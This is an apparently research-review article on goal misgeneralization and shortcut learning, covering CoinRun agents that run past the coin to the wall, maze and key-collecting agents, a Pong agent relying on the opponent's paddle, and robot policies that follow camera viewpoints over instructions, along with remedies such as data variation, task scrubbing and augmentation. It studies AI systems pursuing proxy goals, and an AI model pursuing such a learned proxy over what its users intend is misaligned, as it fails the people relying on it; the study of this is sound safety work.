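Koch and colleagues used PPO to train their CoinRun agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but accessible place. The agent avoided obstacles as competently as before but generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the end of the level.

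The agent trained on varied levels, since Procgen's designers built the generator to force agents to learn general strategies. Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour in an agent that had a different learning algorithm and a memory, and whose training levels came from a pool of nearly 100 million. This variety did not stop the agents from learning the proxy, because the coin's position did not vary along with the other features of the levels.

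Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that switched at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and right. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the small difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one test level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

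Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusion by making the coin invisible. Their default agent earned almost as much reward as when it could see the coin, which suggests that it was finding coins by running into them.

Koch and colleagues next trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, and tested them all on levels where it was always placed at random. The higher the percentage, the less often agents missed the coin and ran to the end. Going from 0 to 2% produced most of the improvement, cutting the rate of this failure to about a third of its original value.

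The size of that effect is surprising because an agent following the proxy loses so little reward at 2%. If an agent that goes right misses about 41% of randomly placed coins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, it misses only about 0.8% of all coins in training. But 200 million training steps, with at most 1,000 per episode, make at least 200,000 episodes, so at least 4,000 episodes have a randomly placed coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later tested training in which levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy were much rarer.

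Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the frequency. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected it anywhere in the level. This finding is fairly solid, since they averaged their results over ten training runs and tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. The training levels therefore did not have to cover every place where the coin might later be, as long as they made running to the wall an unreliable way of getting it.

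### More deaths as the coin moves around

As the coin moved more often in training, the agents in Koch and colleagues' 2021 experiments missed it less often, but they died or got stuck more often on the test levels. The commenter adamShimi pointed this out on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Koch's username), a blog post about the same experiments. He guessed that a few random placements are enough to teach the agent that it must do something more complicated than going right, but not enough to make it good at doing so.

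That is plausible, since an agent fetching a coin from a ledge may need to climb or turn back, and running right gives it little practice at either. Some of the rise could also come from how failures are counted. An agent that runs under a coin on a ledge and reaches the wall counts as a goal failure. If the same agent learns to pursue the coin, tries for the ledge and lands on a saw, it counts as a capability failure, even though its jumping is no worse.

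Testing the agents on ordinary levels would help to separate these explanations, because a real loss of skill should show up there too. In the 2022 version of the paper, the researchers counted capability failures on the training levels but still counted goal failures on levels with a random coin, so the two versions measure different things. For someone who wants the agent to collect coins, the 2021 count suggests that a fall in goal failures may overstate the gain, because some of the agents that now go for the coin die on the way.

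### What the actor and the critic learned

A PPO agent has an actor and a critic. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but only the actor chooses actions when the agent plays, so the two can generalize differently. Perhaps the critic had learned that coins are valuable and the actor had failed to use this.

An earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent seemed to show that the critic assigned value to the coin. jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved and found that it generally no longer received positive value. In one episode they followed, the critic's value estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view.

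This early evidence was weak. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the earlier analysis, commented that the agent in that analysis had been trained on the original CoinRun but tested on levels from the Procgen version, so the images differed in more than the coin's position. Koch and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced the critic, and found that the end wall had a strong influence and the coin only an occasional one. They concluded only that the wall appeared to matter more. A larger test in the 2022 version of the paper, with 950 samples, also supported the conclusion that the critic valued the wall and not the coin.

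The critic had learned to value the end wall, but the actor's behaviour is better described as "keep moving right". When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials. An agent heading for the wall itself would have had a reason to stop there.

This finding fits Koch and colleagues' explanation of why agents learn the proxy. Moving right as far as possible is a very simple rule in terms of the buttons the agent can press, whereas seeking the coin requires the agent to find it in the image and plan a route. The finding also complicates inferring an agent's goal from its critic, since this critic's preference for the wall wrongly predicted what the actor would do when it got there.

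### Cheese in the corner

In the first of their maze experiments, known as Maze I, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. The walls differed from maze to maze. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and navigated to the corner as usual. (In another of their mazes, the competing goals were a colour and a shape.)

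For the 2022 version, the researchers also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner and varied the region's size. Agents still tended to go to the corner unless the region was large. This may be because, when the region is small, an agent can head for the corner, turn toward the cheese once it is close, and lose only a few steps. That policy does well on all the training mazes but fails if the cheese is at the far end of the maze.

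It is less clear why CoinRun agents needed so much less variation in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps the camera matters, since it follows the character in CoinRun and a coin near the end of a level looks much like a coin anywhere else. adamShimi had speculated that a proxy might take fewer examples to correct if it is nearly as complicated as the true goal. Finding a corner in a maze is more complicated than running right, so by this reasoning the maze agent should be easier to correct. It seems to have been harder, although the experiments varied different things and used different learning algorithms.

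*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that some channels in a network of this kind track the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, to see whether they could steer the agent to the new place. The agent was harder to steer towards places farther from the route to the top right corner. When the recordings came from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, the agent mostly went to the top right instead. The network had information about the cheese's location, but the tendency it had learned to go to the top right often outweighed that information.

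### More keys than chests

Keys and Chests is a maze game in which the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

Suppose a training maze contains four keys and eight chests, so the agent can use every key to open a chest. In a test maze with eight keys and four chests, it needs only four of the keys. Koch and colleagues found that the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delays the reward and so reduces the discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

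They describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. adamShimi suggested instead that the agent wants to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. The two descriptions predict different behaviour once the agent has every key, so a further test could tell them apart. On either reading, the agent still values keys after they stop being useful.

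Moving the reward around is not always enough, as this case shows. Keys were scarce throughout training, and rearranging the mazes would not have penalized the agent for collecting too many. The designer would have had to vary the ratio of keys to chests.

Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld gives a similar result when episode length changes. An agent on a 14-by-14 grid earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn no points, but each one destroys a monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, learned to favour shields. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples.

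Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes, because both had experienced periods without monsters. The short episodes did contain evidence about the true goal, since the agent was sometimes rewarded for eating an apple and never for picking up a shield. But a policy that overvalued shields still did well in those episodes, so the agents kept overvaluing them.

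### Objections and practical limits

The most obvious difficulty is that the designer has to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues regard more diverse training as a natural remedy, but think it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. In a game, a designer who notices that a coin never moves can easily move it. Outside a game, too many conditions stay fixed during training for anyone to list. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns before a pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user's meetings, and keeps booking them when the user would prefer a video call.

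Another objection is that levels that distinguish between possible goals may not need rewards. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for Aligned AI, used its proprietary algorithm, ACE, to correct a CoinRun agent. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with a randomly placed coin but received no reward. ACE then produced two hypotheses about the original reward, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. Further training on the chosen hypothesis raised the proportion of coins collected from 59.13% to 71.70%. Without the human choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses collected 65.42%.

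This weakens the claim that the reward itself must distinguish the goal from the proxy during training. It is still consistent with most of the view, because ACE needed levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end. About half of the improvement also depended on a person supplying the missing information.

A more recent test used vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction and usually learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that when researchers moved an object from its usual position, the robot's gripper still went to the old position. For two such models, OpenVLA and pi0, success fell to zero once the object was moved more than 0.2 units. The researchers conclude that the models do not locate objects as they act. If so, the only fix would seem to be training on demonstrations with objects in new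 places.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) gives a more hopeful account. It studied six models that return to familiar locations and examined one, π0.5, in detail. π0.5 still located the moved object, and that information already influenced its actions, but a shortcut from the written instruction often overrode it. Separating the two influences while the robot was running improved both reaching and task success without retraining. So a policy that goes to the wrong place may already have learned much of what it needs to go to the right one. However, the shortcut came from training in which the instruction was a good enough guide to the object's location.

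## The view that what matters is which correlation is broken

Which features a change decorrelates may matter more than whether it alters the image or the level. Recolouring CoinRun levels stops the backdrop from predicting when to jump, and moving the coin stops the right-hand wall from predicting where the reward is. On this view, both remedies work because they make a misleading feature independent of the feature that should guide the agent. Variation does not help if the two features stay equally correlated, and it does harm if they become more so.

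Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) state this view most clearly in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. In a simulator, they told three robot policies to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead. The policies had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from separate projects. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different projects, each with its own scenes and camera positions. The policies had apparently learned to identify the task from the look of the scene and to rely little on the instruction.

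### Measuring the link between two features

Xing and colleagues describe a robot's observation as a set of factors. The relevant factors, u, are those that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the position of the object. The irrelevant factors, v, include the camera viewpoint and the background. A policy takes a shortcut if its actions depend on v, and training gives it an opportunity to do so when u and v are not independent:

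p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) p_train(v).

The strength of the link is the mutual information I(u, v), the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The entropy H of a factor is the number of bits needed to specify it, so eight equally likely object positions have an entropy of 3. Dividing by the average entropy gives the normalized mutual information,

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

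which is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose the training data consist of two equally large sub-datasets that have no viewpoints and no object positions in common. Suppose also that viewpoint and position are independent within each one. Xing and colleagues prove that in this case

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

If each sub-dataset has a single viewpoint and a single position, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and Ī falls to 1/3.

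They conclude that diversity within sub-datasets weakens the misleading correlation, but only in relative terms. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the viewpoint always reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to. In the first case, that bit identifies the object's position. In the second, it only narrows eight positions down to four, so the policy has to use the instruction or its view of the object to determine which of the four is correct.

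The sub-datasets have to overlap for the link to disappear completely. If both contained all eight positions equally often, the viewpoint would not predict the position at all. Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on Ī that drops to zero once the sub-datasets share all their values, but this limit fails if the frequencies differ. Suppose the object is on the left in 90% of the first sub-dataset's episodes and the camera is low in 90% of them, while both figures are 10% in the second. Every combination then occurs in both sub-datasets, yet camera height still predicts the object's side correctly in 82% of all episodes.

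### Ten bowls and ten viewpoints

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, using ten tasks in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, such as in a drawer or on a shelf, and the instruction names that place. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of viewpoints, and trained policies on them. They tested the policies on bowl positions from one sub-dataset combined with viewpoints from the other.

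They trained Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instructions, and two vision-language-action models, MiniVLA and π0. Human raters scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly attempted the task that went with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it took no shortcut.

Several changes to the training data reduced the shortcut. Two changed only the camera, by widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset or bringing the two ranges closer together. Others changed the layout, by adding bowl positions or interspersing the two sets of positions. With enough of these changes, all three models went from no successes on the swapped combinations to some. The shortcut scores fell before the success rates rose, so a policy could stop following the viewpoint before it could do the task. Only Diffusion Policy did not benefit from more bowl positions, perhaps because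 it received no instruction indicating which part of the scene mattered.

A further experiment shows why the amount of variation is a poor guide. The researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten, making the dataset five times as diverse by a simple count, but gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success on new combinations dropped to zero. The camera angle had previously narrowed the ten tasks down to five, but now it identified the task exactly, and the mutual information between viewpoint and task rose from 1 bit to about 3.3.

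The same thing can happen by accident. In one part of Open X-Embodiment, recorded at Berkeley, people moving about in the background changed the scene at roughly the same times as the robot changed tasks, so the background predicted the task. In another part, Language Table, the lighting sometimes changed too, but not along with the task. Xing and colleagues regard only the Berkeley changes as a source of shortcuts.

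### A third object or a synthetic camera

For a test on a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed from the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, filmed from the right. Both bags were always on the table. After further training on these demonstrations, π0 tended to pick the bag they had paired with the camera position, whatever the instruction.

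The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides. In the other, they used an image-generating model, ZeroNVS, to produce a view of each existing demonstration from the opposite camera.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |
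| With a third object, filmed from both sides | 0 | 0.75 |

The synthetic viewpoints change only the images, and they removed most of the shortcut. The third view predicts this, since the misleading feature was the viewpoint and the new images separated it from the task. Adding a third object changes the scene, and it worked without showing the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left.

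The theory does not explain why the third object did better. If all four pairings of object and camera were equally common, Ī would fall from 1 to 0.4, so the camera would still carry some information about the task. Accurate synthetic views of every demonstration would bring Ī down to 0. Flaws in the generated images may have made them less useful than real ones, or the difference may be due to chance. Each condition had ten trials, so the two success rates probably represent 11 and 15 successes out of 20. Chance is a less likely explanation for the third object's improvement over the original 0.2.

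In a related experiment, Xing and colleagues edited objects in the images. They had recorded a banana only from the left camera, on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only from the right, without a cloth. A program cut the target object out of each image, filled in the background, pasted a different object in its place, and put the original object back elsewhere as a distraction. This lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in a simulator, where the robot still took the shortcut more often than not. They did not focus on success rates because imperfect editing made them hard to interpret.

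All of this is imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded actions and receives no reward. The designer can therefore decide in advance how often each viewpoint appears with each object. An RL agent collects its own data, so the correlations in its experience depend partly on its behaviour. A CoinRun agent that almost always runs right will rarely see what happens when it turns back for a coin, even if the level generator places many coins behind it.

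### Pong and the opponent's paddle

An RL example comes from Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the two are nearly always level. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a 99.6% correlation between their heights. An agent can therefore work out the ball's height by watching the opponent's paddle.

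Researchers built an agent whose decisions a person can read. It receives a list of objects and their properties instead of an image, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and picks an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the agent relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal.

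The researchers then hid the opponent's paddle while letting it keep playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary image-based ones dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed the problem. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, as expected for an agent playing properly.

The height of a paddle is part of the game's state, so this cue is structural, and recolouring the screen would not stop it from predicting the ball's position. Replacing the image with a list of objects does not help either, as the readable agent shows. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that describing the scene as objects does not break a correlation between two of them.

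However, the cue is not a goal. Delfosse and colleagues call the problem "goal misalignment", by which they mean pursuing a goal-level proxy. The term fits an agent that runs past the coin to the wall better than it fits the Pong agent. When the paddle disappears, the Pong agent misses the ball without achieving anything else, which is a capability failure.

The remedies do not fit a division between images and levels either. Delfosse and colleagues changed only what the agents observed, by removing the opponent from the list of objects. Agents trained this way could play both the normal game and the version with the hidden paddle. They could no longer aim away from the opponent, but they won anyway by hitting steep shots that were hard to catch.

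Changing the opponent also breaks the correlation. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes two opponents for a custom version of Pong. One always tracked the ball, while the other moved at random whenever the ball was heading for the agent, which is when the agent most needs to know where the ball is. Agents trained against the first scored better in training, but the researchers judged them unsuitable for playing against people because they seemed to be using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position.

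Other Atari games may contain similar shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested people and agents on altered games, mostly made easier, for example by stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road. People who had practised the original improved on 13 of 15 altered games. The agents generally got worse, and even the most robust image-based type lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Agents that received objects instead of pixels coped well with new colours but still did badly after most changes to the gameplay. A lower score on an easier game suggests a shortcut, but a targeted test, such as hiding the paddle, is needed to identify which correlation the agent relied on.

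### The diversity hypothesis

The idea that variation has to match what the agent is supposed to learn has a precursor in the diversity hypothesis, which researchers proposed in 2020 after analyzing a CoinRun agent whose critic had seemed to value the coin. Features are the patterns that parts of a network respond to, such as a saw or the edge of a platform. According to the hypothesis, a network develops features that people can understand at a particular level of detail if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. The researchers expected that enough variation would sometimes fail to produce such features, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

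To test this, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 CoinRun levels, with two agents for each number of levels. All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. On new levels, the agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63%, those trained on 10,000 about 97%, and those trained on 100,000 about 99%. Two of the researchers also judged what share of each network's features made sense. The average was about 20% with 100 training levels and 84% with 100,000. With 100 levels, the network seemed to have memorized how long each level took, using irrelevant background objects.

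The judgments were subjective, and the researchers acknowledged that they could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They considered the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects, and the features that the researchers could interpret were object detectors. The game has only a few low-level visual patterns, and the network's early layers seemed mostly to have memorized particular colour combinations. So the researchers tried to enrich the visuals by retraining the agent with computer-generated sprites (the small pictures used for characters and objects) and adding two kinds of noise to the images. They wanted to improve feature visualization, which searches for the image that most strongly activates part of a network, but it still produced only featureless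 clouds of colour.

They attributed the result to CoinRun's low visual demands. Even with new sprites, an agent could still recognize objects from a few pixels. They concluded that diversity may have to be judged against the demands of the task, which is close to the third view. But the experiment is only indirect evidence for that view, because it measured whether people could interpret the network, not whether the agent relied on the wrong cue.

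The analysis also illustrates why training on more levels does not settle how much value the agent assigns to the coin. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the critic's estimate of success ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate, and training on another 100,000 levels with the coin beside the wall would not push the network toward either.

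### Visual cues that override instructions

More recent work on robots asks what happens when the picture gives away the instruction. Let o be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. *APT* (2026) shows that if the image leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, then

H(a | o) − H(a | o, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | o) ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is how much the instruction helps predict the action. A policy that ignores the instruction therefore loses at most ε in training, and *APT* argues that training tends towards this policy because it is simpler. This resembles CoinRun with very few moved coins, where following the proxy barely reduces the agent's reward. Consistent with this, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that the models it tested still performed well without any instruction.

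The misleading cue can also be a word. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies trained on scenes where reaching a red object meant moving down. When the red object was at the top, the word "red" still triggered a downward movement. In some cases this movement conflicted with what the policy saw, and the robot stalled. More varied images would not necessarily fix this, because the correlation is between a word and a direction.

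In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the viewpoint experiment of Xing and colleagues with more models. They trained each model on two LIBERO tasks filmed from different angles, then gave it each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. With the largest difference between viewpoints, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of trials and MiniVLA took it in all of them, but SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did.

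The correlation in the data was the same for all the models, and it made a shortcut available but did not determine whether a model would use it. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced the vision-language network inside SmolVLA with an earlier version, the average shortcut rate rose from 0 to 45%. They traced the difference to how the models process their inputs. In the early layers, visual information pushed the models they examined towards the action that matched the viewpoint, but in SmolVLA the instruction corrected this in later layers.

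A policy can ignore the misleading cue and still fail, as in the original LIBERO experiments. Here, SmolVLA completed only 10% of the swapped tasks, compared with 62% of those that matched its training.

The type of model also mattered in an RL experiment in *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2025). The agents had to pick up a ball of a named colour in a room where a red box stood next to the right ball. Neural networks came to rely on the cells around the target and did badly when the box was elsewhere. Agents built from decision trees largely ignored the box. They also did better than the neural networks when the box was in its usual place, so part of their advantage may come from learning the task better in general.

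If models differ in how they use a correlation, it may be possible to change the model's training and leave the data alone. Gerigk and colleagues propose a method called task scrubbing. During training, an extra network tries to identify the task from the encoded image, while the image encoder is trained to make this difficult. The total loss is

L = L_action + w L_task,

where L_task is the extra network's error and w is a weight. The program reverses the gradient of L_task before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to increase the error that the extra network is trying to reduce. The visual evidence about the task keeps shifting as a result, and the instruction becomes the steadier guide.

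| Model | Shortcut rate, before → after | Success with viewpoints swapped, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% |
| SmolVLA with an earlier vision-language network | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% |

These are averages over three training runs. For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two, but in the third the model still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. Its success on familiar combinations also fell, from 66% to 45%.

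In an experiment where a real robot placed a cup on the left or right, both the cup's colour and a towel in the background indicated the task during training. The SmolVLA variant with the earlier network followed these cues in every swapped trial before scrubbing and in none afterwards. This result comes from a single training run.

This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the third view. Task and viewpoint were just as strongly correlated in the scrubbed training data as before, and a simple classifier could still identify the task from the scrubbed model's encoding of the image, but the policy had stopped using that information. Breaking the correlation in the data is therefore not the only way to remove a shortcut.

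Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing weight w for each model partly by checking success on the swapped combinations, so a designer without such a test would have to set it some other way. They also tested only pairs of tasks. Scrubbing needs a task label for every demonstration, so the designer must already know that the instruction, not the look of the scene, should decide what the robot does.

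## How far augmentation removes visual shortcuts

The common claim is that augmentation stops an agent from relying on appearance but leaves wrong goals in place. The part about appearance is easier to test, because experimenters can change only how a game looks and see whether a trained agent still plays well. Most benchmarks do not allow this. A new Procgen level, for example, usually changes both the layout and the backdrop, so either could explain a lower score.

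### A platform game that changes only in appearance

Cherepanov and colleagues designed KAGE-Bench around a simple platform game in which the agent has 500 time steps to run as far to the right as it can, over ground that steps up and down. The agent earns reward for covering new ground and loses reward for jumping, standing still and using up time. Because going right is the true goal, the benchmark tests only how agents cope with new visuals.

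The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of visual settings, one for training and one for testing. The settings in a pair differ in one respect, such as the background colour, but have the same physics and reward. For each pair, the researchers trained ten PPO agents without augmentation. Each agent had its own random seed, which determined the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. An episode counted as a success if the agent travelled at least 490 units.

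| What changes | Pairs | Success, training visuals | Success, new visuals | Relative loss of success | Relative loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters over the whole image, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Platform colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% |
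| Distracting shapes and characters | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Look of the agent's own character | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% |

Cherepanov and colleagues call the platform category "layout", but its only pair changes the platforms from cyan to red without changing their geometry, so it tests colour rather than structural randomization.

The drops in success would look smaller under a more lenient measure. A perfect run covers about 500 units in 500 steps, and an agent fails if it wastes more than about ten steps. With new filters, agents still covered 88% of their usual distance.

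Even so, the agents had clearly lost a skill. A policy that always jumps to the right succeeds in 59% of episodes, far more than the trained agents did under new filters. Its return is about −5,000 because jumps are heavily penalized, whereas the agents trained without filters averaged between about −9 and −581 with their usual visuals. They had learned to jump sparingly, and with the new filters they presumably could no longer detect where a jump was necessary.

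The pairs behind the averages differ widely. Among the filters, coarse pixelation reduced agents' success by 34%, while a 180-degree hue shift reduced it by 99%. Removing all colour reduced success from 1.00 to 0.02. The outlines of the platforms were probably still visible, so these agents seem to have relied on a visual shortcut, using colour to find the platforms.

Other losses are harder to attribute to shortcuts. Adding seven moving shapes identical to the agent's own character cut success by 92%, but the agent received only one frame at a time and may have had no way to tell which shape was its own. Bystanders drawn from the game's 27 character designs did not reduce success as long as they stayed at fixed places in the level.

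The ranking of the categories is specific to this benchmark. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, keeping a mix of severe and mild cases, and they warn that the ranking may differ for other agents. The scores are also optimistic, because they use the best result each run reached at any point in training, separately for the old and new visuals. A designer who has never seen the new visuals could not know when to stop training to get that result.

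### Augmentation on the eight hardest pairs

The researchers then added augmentation on eight of the hardest pairs. Cutout with randomly coloured patches helped on seven of them. Success rose from 0.06 to 0.34 with the seven lookalike shapes, from 0.04 to 0.23 with four added lights, and from 0.04 to 0.16 with increased brightness. With the shifted hue, it rose only from 0.01 to 0.03.

At their best, all of these agents succeeded in every training episode, whereas the unaugmented agents had not, so some of the improvement on new visuals may come from more reliable learning. Success with the new visuals was still far below 1.00, so colour cutout had removed only a small part of the agents' dependence on appearance.

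Zelezetsky and colleagues point out that augmentation methods assume the training transformations cover the changes at test time, and can fail when those changes are of a different kind. The pattern here fits that, since random coloured patches look more like distracting shapes than like a shift in every colour at once.

On the eighth pair, colour cutout lowered success on red platforms from 0.32 to 0.04 and raised the relative loss from 62.8% to 96.0%. Cutout may have taught the agents to ignore solid blocks of unfamiliar colour, and a red platform looks much like one of those blocks to an agent trained only on cyan platforms.

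Four other methods failed to learn the game, with success of about 0.01 even on the training visuals. They were PPO with random cropping and resizing, DrQ, SVEA, and the method of *CURL* (2020), which trains the encoder to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image. Cherepanov and colleagues attribute the failures to changes in where things appear on screen, since the agent has to judge how far away a ledge is and when to jump. Cropping sometimes removed the agent's character from the picture.

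That explanation is most convincing for the PPO agents, because PPO learned the game well with colour cutout. CURL, DrQ and SVEA also use different learning algorithms, so their failure may have other causes. Cropping prevented learning in this game, although it had worked best in half of the Procgen games.

### Training on more than one background

Varying the background during training worked much better than cutout. Agents trained on a black background lost 98.9% of their success when the background changed to a new colour (purple, lime or indigo), while agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 18.8%.

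The loss nearly disappeared when the training and test backgrounds were both photographs. Agents trained on one photograph lost 9.6% of their success on another, and agents trained on three lost nothing. The results were almost the same when the agent's character was an animated skeleton. Agents trained on black backgrounds lost 93.3% when the test backgrounds were photographs.

A single photograph gave most of the benefit, so the number of backgrounds doesn't fully explain it. On a black background, an agent can treat anything that isn't black as part of the game. That rule probably fails on a photograph, even one that never changes, because a photograph contains many colours and edges unrelated to the platforms.

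This is good evidence that varied visuals can remove a shortcut almost completely. But the simulator rendered these backgrounds behind the platforms and the character, which is hard to do by augmenting a finished image.

### Crops and colour changes in 2020

Grigsby and Qi (2020) found a similar pattern earlier in continuous control, where the agent sets the forces on a simulated body. In *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels*, they modified the DeepMind Control Suite so that the same movements could appear with hundreds of floor textures, landscape photographs as backgrounds, new body colours, and small changes to the camera and lighting. They trained agents on the default appearance and tested them on 100 new ones, changing either one visual feature or all of them.

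All three kinds of agent in the table below trained on randomly shifted images, as in DrQ. Two also trained with colour jitter or random convolution. The task is to swing a ball into a cup, and the scores are averages over five training runs.

| What changes | Shifts only | With colour jitter | With random convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 935 | 956 | 949 |
| Lighting | 919 | 955 | 948 |
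| Camera | 873 | 890 | 865 |
| Body colour | 261 | 928 | 938 |
| Floor | 147 | 949 | 933 |
| Background | 119 | 509 | 582 |
| Everything | 103 | 322 | 411 |

Colour transformations almost eliminated the performance losses caused by new floors and body colours, and shifts alone did nearly the same for small camera movements. Neither fully eliminated the losses caused by landscape photographs.

Grigsby and Qi also checked whether the network had learned to ignore the floor. They rendered one state with hundreds of different floors and measured how much the encoder's output varied. It varied much less in agents trained with random convolution than in agents trained with shifts alone. This is more direct evidence than a score because it measures the invariance that augmentation is meant to produce.

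The result was weaker on harder tasks. With colour jitter, a walking agent's score fell from 925 to 535 on new floors and to 72 when everything changed. A hopping agent's score fell from 848 to about 2. On some tasks, colour jitter also lowered the score with the default look, from 917 to 799 in one where the agent spins an object with a finger.

SVEA and SADA have since made it easier to train with strong transformations, so these scores don't show what augmentation can achieve now.

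### How many training runs the evidence rests on

Some early results for augmentation came from very few training runs. Atari 100k tests how well an agent learns 26 Atari games from limited play. Kostrikov and colleagues averaged five runs on this benchmark and reported that DrQ beat CURL and set a new record. The CURL researchers had started with three runs but increased this to 20 because the scores varied so much.

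*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) criticizes comparisons of average scores that ignore the uncertainty from using only a few runs. Its comparison on Atari 100k used 100 runs per algorithm. Most of CURL's apparent gain came from a scoring rule that used maximum scores. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) also notes that the relative gains originally reported for CURL and DrQ shrank when the number of seeds rose to 100.

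This criticism concerns how quickly agents learn games that they then play unchanged, not whether augmentation removes visual shortcuts.

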